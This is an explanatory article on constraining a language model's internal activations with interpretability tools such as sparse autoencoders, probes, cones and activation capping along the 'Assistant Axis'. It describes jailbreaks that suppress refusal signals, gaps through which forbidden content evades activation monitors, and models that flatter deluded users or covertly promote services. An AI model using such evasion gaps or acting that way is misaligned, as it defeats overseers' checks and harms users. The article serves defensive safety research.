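# Using interpretability features to define what a language model is permitted to think about

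## Activations, features and the idea of a permitted set

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In a language model, that means the numbers the model computes while it reads a text and predicts the next word. Researchers can record all of these numbers and alter them while the model runs. They have also learned to match some patterns in the numbers with subjects a person would recognise, such as a landmark, a security hole in a program or a flattering answer.

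Most safety methods of this kind detect patterns associated with something harmful, then raise an alarm or suppress them. A developer can instead specify what internal activity a model may have while it does its job, and treat any other activity as a violation. Here, "think about" is shorthand for what the model's activations represent, and does not imply consciousness.

### Activations and the residual stream

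A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an update from the vector at a token's position and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds it to the vector at that token's position. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

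An activation, written h, is the vector of d numbers at one layer for one token, where d is typically in the thousands. A 300-token reply from a model with 40 layers produces 12,000 activations in the residual stream alone, and a rule about permitted activity must pass or fail each one that its builder chooses to check.

Individual activations are hard to interpret. In the small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), one neuron (one of the numbers computed inside a layer) responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A rule permitting that neuron to be active would permit all four.

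### Concepts as directions

The usual way out is to look at directions in the space of activations instead of single numbers. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature present in the text. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as a function that assigns a number to each text, for instance how far the text is about dogs. The hypothesis then reads

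h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text and aᵢ is its direction. Most of the strengths are zero for any given text, since a sentence about a tennis final has nothing to do with most of what a model can represent.

There is good evidence that many features are directions, and also that some are not. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a weak form of the hypothesis (some features are directions) from a strong form (all the features a network uses are directions). Against the strong form, it lists studies that found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a spiral.

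Neel Nanda and others studied a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers that used the model's activations to predict whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers had them predict instead whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The activations encoded the board, but in different terms from the ones people first tried. Likewise, a permission written in human terms may not match how the model divides up the subject.

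### More features than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but a language model has to represent far more than a few thousand things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually all present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, the network stored more of them in directions that were no longer perpendicular, which is called superposition.

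Features interfere with each other when their directions are not perpendicular. Suppose five features have directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, each of its two neighbours also reads about 0.31, even though neither is present. The network can subtract a small threshold and discard whatever falls below it, which works as long as few features are active at once.

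Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k features are active at a time, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features so that a linear readout recovers each one approximately. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their proofs also show that the direction that writes a feature into the activation can differ from the one that best reads it out. The readout direction for "cat" has to be nearly orthogonal to the direction that writes "happy", but the two writing directions may overlap. A permission rule that confuses a feature's writing and reading directions will wrongly flag harmless text.

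### The sparse autoencoder

Superposition means that nobody can list a model's features by listing its neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the list afterwards. It is a small second network that researchers train on a large stock of recorded activations. Its encoder turns each activation into a longer vector z with one entry per latent:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

W_e is a matrix of learned weights, b_e is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents:

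ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction belonging to one latent. Whatever the sum fails to reproduce is the leftover, e = h − ĥ, also called the reconstruction error. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over the stock of activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_n)

The squared term penalizes reconstruction error. The other term penalizes latent activity, so the SAE tends to reconstruct each activation from few latents. λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Raising it reduces the number of active latents but increases the reconstruction error.

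For example, suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions, with an offset of −0.2 for each latent, and b_d is zero. People have looked at the texts that activate each latent and labelled the latents "cooking", "poisons" and "football". A recipe with a faint hint of toxicology produces h = (2.0, 0.1).

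| Latent | Direction · h | After the offset | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooking | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| poisons | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| football | −1.28 | −1.48 | 0 |

The decoder returns ĥ = 1.8 × (1, 0) = (1.8, 0), which leaves an error of e = (0.2, 0.1). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.05 for the error plus 0.18 for the activity, or 0.23. A rule that uses only the latents and permits "cooking" would allow this activation, even though the entire trace of poison is in e, which the rule doesn't check. How much real dictionaries leave out has to be measured, but any rule based on latents needs some policy for the error.

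Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer with 512 neurons. They deliberately chose a simple encoder because stronger mathematical methods for extracting sparse features from a compressed vector might recover features that the model itself cannot use. Restricting those features would not constrain the model.

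### Probes

A probe is simpler than an SAE. To build one for deception, a researcher collects activations from texts labelled deceptive or honest, then fits a direction b and a threshold c so that b · h is above c for the deceptive texts and below c for the honest ones. The probe covers only the property its labels describe, whereas an SAE is trained without labels and produces thousands of latents that people have to interpret afterwards.

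A probe is often the better tool for that one property. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) cites growing evidence that SAEs often do worse than linear baselines. Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours about becoming "a big convert to probes".

A good probe score can still mislead. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes an image model that detects a snout, fur and eyes in one layer and a whole dog's head only in a later one. A probe for dog heads will already succeed at the earlier layer, because the parts predict the whole. Its success shows that the information is available there, but not that the model has put it together.

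The larger limitation for a permitted set is coverage. Fifty accurate probes for fifty dangers give no information about the fifty-first.

### Blocklists and allowlists

Computer security has dealt with the same choice for decades. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for the US standards agency NIST, contrasts antivirus software, which blocks known bad programs and lets all others run (a blocklist), with software that permits only known good programs (an allowlist).

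A blocklist errs by permitting too much, and an allowlist by permitting too little. Suppose a model answers questions for a bank's customers. A blocklist on its activations might cover weapons, malware and deception, but it would miss a new kind of fraud that nobody had listed. An allowlist might cover accounts, payments, arithmetic and ordinary courtesy. It could stop the fraud if the fraud involves something outside those subjects, but it would also stop the model when a customer mentions a funeral to explain a late payment.

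Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made the classic argument for preferring the second kind of error in their 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a security course. They argue that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon complains about, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that excludes tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. They add that some objects in a large system will always get too little thought, so the default for those objects should be no access.

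The argument applies only partly to activations. It holds for permissions that are too narrow, but a permission that is too wide fails as silently as any blocklist. Sedgewick and colleagues warn against allowlists that check only filenames, since an attacker can give a malicious file a harmless file's name. A latent's label has a similar weakness. It is someone's summary of the texts that activate the latent, and the latent may also respond to other things.

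Refusals also add up faster for a language model than for a desktop computer. If a rule wrongly flags one harmless token in a thousand, and the errors are independent, it will interrupt about 39% of harmless 500-token replies. Sedgewick and colleagues find allowlists most practical on centrally managed machines with a steady workload, such as a kiosk that runs only a web browser. The bank's model is fairly close to a kiosk, but a general-purpose assistant is very different from one. They also describe a graylist for doubtful items that need a decision, and they recommend running any new allowlist in a monitoring-only mode before letting it block anything.

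Unlike a program, which either runs or does not, an activation is a blend of many features at varying strengths, plus interference. An allowlist for activations therefore has to specify which features are permitted and how strong each may be.

### Where the ambition comes from

The hope of controlling a model through a complete list of its features goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. Behavioural tests cannot provide that confidence because they cover only some inputs. A complete list of features would support universal claims about the model and would cover dangers nobody had anticipated. In a network without superposition, the list would simply be the neurons, so they treated superposition as an obstacle to safety as well as a scientific puzzle.

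They proposed to show that none of a model's deception features takes part in certain circuits, meaning the chains of computation that lead from features to actions. The model would still have those features, because a model that represents the world has to represent bad behaviour too. A year later, Olah restated the ambition as being able to say that a model will never lie, and gave it "a significant chance of not working". The critical essay *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* calls the strategy enumerative safety and credits the phrase to Nanda.

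The argument assumes that everything that matters for behaviour is present as a feature the method can find, and that each feature has the same meaning in every context. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team disputes the first assumption in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. A chess program may move its knights correctly through a combination of habits, without any part of it representing the rule. A list of its features would then omit the rule, even though the program follows it. The essay also questions the second assumption. For example, a counter used in an internal procedure makes sense only to someone who understands that procedure.

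A permitted set also requires a definite list of features to find. If a model stores three colours and three shapes, a large enough dictionary may learn nine coloured shapes instead of the six real parts, and enlarging it further adds entries without adding understanding. The best recent evidence for a definite list is a proof about activations that are built exactly from sparse features, in texts that combine those features richly enough. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that no other dictionary can then describe the activations exactly with fewer features per text. Under the same conditions, any exact dictionary with fewer entries must sometimes use at least twice as many features per text.

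They then trained SAEs of many sizes on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. This is more stability than many researchers expected, but the other 30% had no match in at least one larger dictionary, and the result may not hold for chat models.

Finally, harm has to be visible in features or in circuits that people can trace. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* objects that a feature resembling a gun may be part of a dangerous system or of one that recognises guns, and that danger often comes from how harmless parts combine. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports features for deception, power seeking and dangerous content in Claude 3 Sonnet, but says it has not shown that any of them are useful for safety.

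Researchers have since disagreed about the whole programme. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress, and according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues, however, that work on simple, faithful circuits is still advancing and that full understanding is still worth pursuing.

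A permitted set requires less than enumerative safety does, because its builder has to identify only the features that a job requires and can leave the rest unnamed. According to the theory of Peng and colleagues, the required features are easier to find, since dictionaries recover the most common features in their training data first and the rare ones only as the dictionaries grow. But an unnamed feature counts as a violation only if it shows up in something the rule measures. A rare and dangerous feature with no latent of its own may appear only in the leftover, as the poison did in the recipe.

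## Stating what the model may represent

A program cannot check a policy written in plain English, such as "The assistant may discuss banking." A checkable rule takes an activation h from a particular layer and token and returns a pass or a fail. Its builder can write it as a list of permitted latents, a cone of permitted directions, or a boundary that activations must not cross, but each version leaves something unchecked.

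### Lists, cones and boundaries

To write a list, the builder takes an SAE, reads the labels of its latents and puts those that the job needs into a permitted set P. An activation passes if

z_j(h) = 0 for every latent j outside P

If the bank's model has a dictionary of 131,072 latents and the job needs 2,000 of them, the other 129,072 must stay at zero. The rule does not limit how strongly a permitted latent may respond, although the builder can add a maximum for each. It also does not limit the reconstruction error, which is where the recipe's trace of poison ended up. P applies only to the dictionary it was written for, so the builder has to write it again after retraining the SAE. Small changes in an SAE's size or sparsity can produce a very different dictionary with a similar error, as Rocchi, Fel and Franchi point out in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*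 (2025).

A cone describes the activation itself. Given permitted directions a₁ to a_p, an activation passes if

h = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + α_p a_p, with every α at least zero

Rocchi and colleagues call the set of all such sums a "concept cone". The weights are non-negative because an SAE's latents are non-negative, so every reconstruction, minus the fixed offset b_d, lies in the cone of the SAE's own dictionary.

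A cone allows no leftover, which is too strict when there are fewer permitted directions than dimensions. The cone is then an infinitely thin slice of the space, and almost every real activation falls outside it, so the builder has to accept activations within some distance of the cone. Too many directions can make the rule too loose. For example, the cone of directions at 0°, 120° and 240° covers the whole plane, so a rule that permits those three excludes nothing. If the directions in a d-dimensional space were random, the cone would more likely than not fill the space once there were more than 2d of them. Limiting how many directions may be active at once avoids this. The cone also doesn't limit an activation's overall strength, so if h is in the cone, 100h is too.

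A boundary function is the most general of the three. It can be a set of linear inequalities, Φh ≤ ξ, where each row of the matrix Φ is a direction and the matching entry of ξ is the largest dot product the activation h may have with it. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn such inequalities from examples labelled safe or unsafe, and *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) examines whether flat boundaries are the best shape. A boundary function can also be a single score with a limit, s(h) ≤ τ, such as the distance from the average harmless activation. The inequalities don't constrain movement at right angles to every row of Φ, so with 50 rows and 4,096 dimensions, an activation can move in at least 4,046 independent directions without changing whether it is permitted. A distance score can constrain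 all 4,096 dimensions, but nobody can tell from the score which subjects it permits.

With the ReLU encoder described earlier, the list is a special case of the inequalities. Latent j is zero exactly when w_j · h + b_j ≤ 0, where w_j is its row of the encoder, so excluding 129,072 latents imposes 129,072 inequalities. The advantage of the list is that each latent has a label that a colleague or an auditor can dispute.

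### A direction nobody permitted

Lists and cones can give different results for the same activation, even with the same dictionary and permissions. For example, three directions of length 1 in a plane, at 0°, 60° and 120°, have coordinates (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, 0.87). The first and third add up to the second.

Suppose the builder permits the directions at 0° and 120° but not the one at 60°. The cone contains every direction between 0° and 120°, so it includes the one at 60°. For the list, let the encoder use the same three directions, each with an offset of −0.5.

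| Activation | Latents at 0°, 60°, 120° | List | Cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1 at 0° | 0.5, 0, 0 | pass | pass |
| Length 1 at 60° | 0, 0.5, 0 | fail | pass |
| Length 1 at 270° | 0, 0, 0 | pass | fail |

The last row shows the gap in the list. An activation pointing straight down triggers no latent, so the list allows it however long it is, and all of it ends up in the reconstruction error.

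No rule can resolve the middle row from the activation alone, because the activation is (0.5, 0.87) whether the model represents both permitted concepts at strength 1 or only the forbidden one. The list will therefore sometimes stop a harmless pair, and the cone will sometimes pass the forbidden concept. Exact coincidences are less likely in thousands of dimensions, but approximate ones do occur. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) trained a second, smaller SAE on the directions in a first SAE's dictionary to see whether they break down further. A latent for Albert Einstein in the language model GPT-2 broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, and German. Permitting a cone built from those four directions would have come close to permitting Einstein without listing him.

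That is harmless for Einstein, but anyone building a cone should still sample directions from its interior and test what they do. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how such a check can work. It describes a search for cones in which every direction controls whether a model refuses a request, followed by tests of 256 directions sampled from each cone. The search found such cones with up to five dimensions in every model tested. It looked for directions that share one property, whereas a permitted cone joins unrelated subjects, so there is less reason to expect its interior to be safe.

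### Representing a harm and acting on it

A model has to represent a harm in order to refuse to help with it, warn someone about it or advise its victim. If the permitted features exclude everything dangerous, the model can't do any of these things.

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, contains evidence for and against banning features. The researchers found a feature for scam emails, and when they raised it artificially, the model could write a scam email that it would ordinarily refuse to write. But when someone asked the model how to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" was a general one for harm, active on texts about drugs, card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. A rule that banned this feature would have interfered with the refusal. The researchers also warn against reading much into the mere presence of such features,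 since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a direction for harmfulness that differs from the direction for refusal. The harmfulness signal was clearest at the last token of the user's instruction, and the refusal signal appeared slightly later, at the formatting tokens between the instruction and the reply. Adding either direction to the activations of a harmless request made the model refuse it, so the researchers needed another test to distinguish the two, which they describe in a post of the same title. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", but the model generally still answered "No" when they added the refusal direction instead.

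Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal in place. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in five model families. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are furthest apart in the late layers. A permission must therefore specify the layer and tokens it applies to, as well as the features.

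Refusal separates from harm recognition more cleanly in some models than in others. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared four open models. In OLMo-3, deleting the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25% to zero and barely changed the model's moral judgements. In Llama-3.1, deleting it also lowered accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to about 60%, far more than deleting random directions did. Steering by adding the harm direction flipped a third of a Qwen model's judgements, but an apparent effect on Llama-3.1 disappeared in a stricter test that compared it with random directions of the same size. Anyone who wants to permit recognition of harm while restricting something else has to confirm that the two can be separated in the model they are using.

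Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, give more direct evidence that recognising harm differs from producing it. They scored every weight in a model by how much it supported harmful answers, then set the highest-scoring ones to zero, sparing those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed only about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The models then produced far less harmful material under jailbreaks, but could still recognise harmful requests, refuse them and explain the risks. Side effects included more refusals of innocent questions about finance, and training on a few harmful examples largely restored the old behaviour. The method finds weights rather than features, so it does not by itself identify anything in the activations that a permission could check.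 But the results suggest that banning a dangerous subject would impair the model's ability to recognise harm, while its ability to produce harm depends partly on something else.

Recognizing a harmful request also doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse it. *SafeDepth* (2026) studied models in which a router varies the computation each token receives. In some cases, a probe at layer 16 strongly identified a request as harmful, but changing one later routing decision turned a refusal into a harmful answer. The layer 16 activation would be the same in both cases, so a rule that checks only that layer couldn't distinguish them.

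### Permitted parts, forbidden plans

A model can represent something through a combination of features that each stand for something else. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of a dictionary with no latent for New York City, where "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together would be enough to specify it. Plans can be represented in the same way. A bank could reasonably permit its assistant to represent taxes and the firm tone of a final debt reminder, but the two can combine into a plan to send a threatening message while posing as the tax office.

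Linear rules are poorly suited to forbidding two concepts together while permitting each alone, because the regions they define are convex. A cone, a set of linear inequalities and a list with a ReLU encoder each define a convex region, which contains every point between any two of its points. Suppose a rule permits concept A alone at strength 2 and concept B alone at strength 2. A convex region must then also permit the activation halfway between them, which has A and B both at strength 1. It can forbid the pair only at higher strengths. To forbid the pair at any strength, the builder needs a logical condition or a score whose permitted region isn't convex.

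In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for 23 elements of a conversation, such as "threaten", "taxation", "build trust" and "payment tools", and wrote logical rules that join them with AND and OR. The rule for tax scams fires when the detector finds both "threaten" and "taxation", but allows either one alone. The rules form a blocklist, but an allowlist could use the same elements and logic.

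The tests covered nine kinds of misuse on the model Mistral-7B, using conversations written by another language model. Each kind also had 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. The rules wrongly flagged at most 2% of these in any category. A detector trained on each kind of misuse as a whole wrongly flagged 7% on average, and 35% for phishing. The rules flagged 8.8% of ordinary conversations in one public collection and 0.8% in another. At those rates, a bank with 10,000 conversations a day would have between 80 and 880 interruptions a day.

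The elements of a plan may appear at different tokens, so Rozenfeld and colleagues record whether each element has appeared anywhere in a window, usually the whole conversation. In 54% of the harmful conversations that the system caught, some token had several elements active at once. Every rule requires at least two elements, so in the other 46% they must have appeared at different tokens, and checking one token at a time would have missed those conversations. The drawback of a long window is that unrelated subjects accumulate in it. After an hour, a friendly conversation may have included both a discussion of taxes and a threat quoted from a film.

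Rules about pairs again require a choice between blocklists and allowlists. A job with 200 permitted concepts has 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million triples. A blocklist of combinations will miss some that should be forbidden, and an allowlist will stop most conversations on their first unusual turn. A reasonable compromise is to permit ordinary concepts in any combination and require explicit permission for combinations that include a concept with an obvious harmful use.

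### The objection from high-level behaviour

*Critiques of Interpretability*, a chapter in a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, argues that risk often comes from high-level behaviours rather than individual features, so a search for risky components can miss the capabilities that cause harm. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is more pessimistic, arguing that none of the field's findings so far have held up over time.

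The objection holds for lists of simple subjects, but a feature can represent something more complex. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) treats a user's harmful intent as a direction that a linear readout can recover, and several of the elements in *GAVEL* are behaviours, such as posing as a human. In one test, a model slipped promotion of its own services into medical advice. GPT-4 detected 24% of these conversations from the text, while a rule requiring both "build trust" and a healthcare topic detected 73%. This shows that a rule can respond to conduct as well as subject matter. However, a good doctor also builds trust while discussing health, so the rule would need testing on honest advice before anyone relied on it.

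An allowlist can also stop a plan without representing the whole plan, as long as the plan needs some part that the list doesn't permit. It fails when every part is ordinary enough to be permitted. Suppose a shop's assistant recommends the most expensive brand slightly too often. Each recommendation involves only products, prices and politeness, and any single recommendation could be honest. The harm is in the pattern across thousands of conversations, so no rule about a single activation or conversation will detect it. The critics are right about this kind of harm, and the operator has to measure outcomes instead.

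### A pharmacy assistant

For example, an assistant on a pharmacy's website might be allowed to discuss doses and overdoses but not to help anyone poison another person. If its dictionary has a reliable latent for each concept involved, which is a generous assumption, a first draft of the permission might list medicines, doses, side effects, overdose, emergency care and everyday conversation, and leave out "poisoning a person".

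| Customer's message | First draft | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller | passes the answer | passes the answer |
| Says a toddler has swallowed six tablets | passes the answer | passes the answer |
| Suspects that someone is tampering with her mother's tea | stops the emergency advice | passes the emergency advice |
| Asks for help poisoning her husband | stops the refusal as well as any instructions | passes the refusal, stops instructions |

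The first draft fails on the third message, where a correct reply may save a life. It prevents harm on the fourth, but it cannot distinguish a refusing model from a complying one, so the operator's log will show the same alarm for both.

Under the revised rule, the model may represent anything while it reads the customer's message, because the customer chose the subject. While it writes the reply, "poisoning a person" is a conditional latent, which may be active only if "refusing", "warning" or "emergency care" is active within 20 tokens before or after it. The window has to extend in both directions because Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness signal before the refusal signal, and a rule that required both at the same token could stop correct refusals. To look ahead, the website must hold back the latest 20 tokens until the check is complete.

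A reply could get around this by opening with a warning and then explaining the method. To prevent that, the builder can allow "step-by-step instructions" alongside "poisoning a person" only when "emergency care" is also active, since advice on helping a victim also comes in steps. Each addition closes one gap but makes the rule harder to check by hand. Rozenfeld and colleagues recommend starting from one concrete misuse, defining a few elements that capture it, and then writing the rule, because very narrow elements make rules unwieldy and very broad ones cause false alarms.

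The hardest case is a customer who asks three questions over an afternoon: which tablets have no taste, how much would be dangerous for a grown man, and how soon he would notice. The model can answer each question without the "poisoning a person" latent. A condition on the whole conversation could catch "tasteless", "dangerous amount" and "another adult" occurring together, but it would also catch a customer who crushes her husband's tablets into his food because he has trouble swallowing and is afraid of giving him too much. If the model has inferred what the customer intends, a feature for harmful intent may separate the two customers. If it has not, the model's activations may not differ between them in any way that a rule could use, and the assistant should pass the conversation to a pharmacist, who can ask why the customer wants to know.

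## Drawing a boundary from examples of safe and unsafe activity

Writing a permission one latent at a time takes a lot of labelling, and the conditions multiply quickly, as they did in the pharmacy rule. A builder can instead collect examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, record the model's activations on both, and fit a boundary between the two sets of activations. The simplest boundary has one direction and one threshold.

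### The Assistant Axis

A chat model can play many characters, and its developers train it to play a helpful assistant by default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the residual stream that measures how close a model is to that default. They used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They started with 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost. Each role had five system prompts, which are instructions that a model reads before the conversation, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt. That made 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers dropped roles with too few suitable answers. Averaging the activations over the remaining answers gave a vector for each role. They also collected 1,200 answers from the model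 acting as itself. The axis at each layer is then

v = (average activation for the default answers) − (average of the role vectors)

where the second average covers only roles that the model fully adopted.

The researchers also searched for the direction along which the role vectors differed most. This direction was close to v, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model (1 would mean the same direction). Evaluators and consultants were at the Assistant end, and ghosts and bards were at the other. Pushing activations away from the Assistant end made the models more willing to invent human names and birthplaces, while pushing towards it made them resist jailbreaks.

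### Activation capping

To turn the axis into a rule, Lu and colleagues update each activation as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here τ is the threshold and ⟨h, v⟩ is the dot product of h and v, which equals the projection of h on v because the formula assumes that v has length 1. The update raises any projection below τ to exactly τ and leaves the others unchanged, so τ is a floor, even though the method is called activation capping. For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 2.

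| h before | ⟨h, v⟩ | ⟨h, v⟩ − τ | Minimum with 0 | h after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0 | (4, 1) |
| (3, −1) | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | (3.6, −0.2) |

The second activation now has a projection of 2, and its component perpendicular to v is unchanged. The allowed region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, defined by a single inequality of the kind described earlier, ⟨h, v⟩ ≥ τ. This leaves most of the activation unrestricted. Even together, all the directions that distinguish the roles accounted for only 19–34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats.

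To set τ, the researchers computed the projections of their recorded answers, in and out of character, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th best balanced safety and capability, and was close to the average projection of the default answers. If the default answers are spread evenly around that average, about half of them fall below the floor, so the cap adjusts many ordinary answers, though perhaps only slightly. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, however, describes the cap as a light touch that acts only when activations leave their normal range.

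Capping a single layer had too little effect. The best settings applied the cap at every token, across layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers tested the cap on 1,100 jailbreak prompts covering 44 categories of harm. Each prompt told the model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Without the cap, these prompts succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models, while the same questions without the character succeeded 0.5–4.5% of the time. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%, or by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Both figures are relative, so even with a 60% reduction, a model that gave harmful answers to 80% of the prompts would still do so for about a third of them.

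Four benchmarks measured whether the model lost capability: IFEval for following instructions (541 problems), MMLU Pro for general knowledge (1,400), GSM8k for school mathematics (1,000) and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence (171). The best settings caused no overall loss, and some settings slightly improved a few scores.

### Was the setting chosen on the test data?

Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of threshold and layers on the jailbreak prompts and the four benchmarks, picked the best combination, and reported its results on the same prompts and benchmarks. Because they chose the best of many settings, those results are probably partly due to luck.

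Harmful responses fell by tens of percentage points, far more than the random error of a point or two expected with 1,100 prompts. The finding that capability did not suffer is less certain, because a loss of one or two points could easily go unnoticed. The researchers also added up the changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another. In a related experiment, the change to different software alone lowered scores by 2–3%.

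The researchers tested the cap on new material mainly by replaying a handful of simulated conversations. Without the cap, Qwen told a user with delusions about awakening an AI, "You're not losing touch with reality." With it, Qwen hedged and steered the user towards healthier behaviour. In another conversation, uncapped Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model recognised signs of serious distress. Operators would most want to prevent failures like these, but a few hand-picked conversations cannot give a failure rate. All 1,100 jailbreaks also came from one collection of prompts that assign the model a character, so the results may not carry over to attacks that leave it in its usual role. Anyone who adopts the method should set aside some prompts, including other kinds of attack, before tuning the threshold.

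Capping along the direction of greatest variation among the roles prevented fewer harmful responses than capping along v, even though the two directions are similar. In Qwen, the change of direction also moved the best threshold from the 25th percentile to the 1st. A builder therefore has to recompute the axis and retune the threshold for each model.

### Angels and demons

Distance from the Assistant end of the axis is a rough guide to harm. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen, Llama and Gemma 2,750 different openings, each combining a role with a harmless question, and followed each opening with 440 harmful requests. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Position on the axis explains at most about a quarter of the variation. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but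 the models gave harmful answers more often as the demon.

The cap treats both as violations. Like an allowlist, it excludes the angel for not being the Assistant, whether or not an angel would do any harm. That suits the bank's model, which has no reason to play either, but it would be a serious flaw in an app for writing fiction, and none of the four benchmarks measures fiction or role-play. Conversations about users' emotional problems and about whether AI systems are conscious also moved the models far from the Assistant without any attack, while coding conversations did not. The cap would therefore act much more often on a support line than in a coding tool.

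A second direction might separate the angel from the demon. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) examined a model whose training had given it an evil persona. The model's activations moved sharply along an "evil" direction during successful jailbreaks that invoked the persona, but stayed near their usual level during direct malicious requests that failed. A builder could set a ceiling on that direction as well as a floor on the Assistant Axis, but the ceiling would be an ordinary ban on a known harm.

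### The Safety Polytope

Chen and colleagues learn many such limits at once. Their method, the Safety Polytope, starts by passing the activation through a small network that they call the concept encoder:

f = ReLU(Wh + b)

The result f has 16,384 entries. The formula is the same as for an SAE's encoder, but training rewards this encoder for separating safe from unsafe examples, not for reconstructing h. The rule then permits the activation if

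φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k for every k from 1 to K

Each inequality divides the space of possible f in two and allows only one side, called a half-space. The allowed region is the intersection of all K half-spaces. This region is a polytope, and its flat sides are called facets. Because of the ReLU, a facet in the space of f can be a bent boundary in the space of h. The rule can therefore, in principle, permit two concepts separately but forbid them together, which flat boundaries on h cannot do.

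For the main experiments, the researchers attacked each model and recorded the activation at layer 20 for every token of its responses. If a response was unsafe, they labelled all its tokens unsafe, including the commas. Training then minimises the following losses:

- for a safe example, the sum over all k of max(0, κ + φ_k · f − ξ_k)
- for an unsafe example, max(0, κ − φ_z · f + ξ_z), where z is the one facet assigned to that example

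The margin κ is a positive number that keeps examples off the boundary. Two further penalties discourage active entries in f and large values in φ. A safe example must satisfy every facet, but an unsafe example only has to violate the one assigned to it, z. The algorithm first sets z to the facet that the example violates most. It then randomly reassigns some examples to other facets they violate, so that the unsafe examples aren't all assigned to a few facets.

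For example, take two facets with limits of 4 and 3 and a margin of 1.

| Example | φ₁ · f (limit 4) | φ₂ · f (limit 3) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
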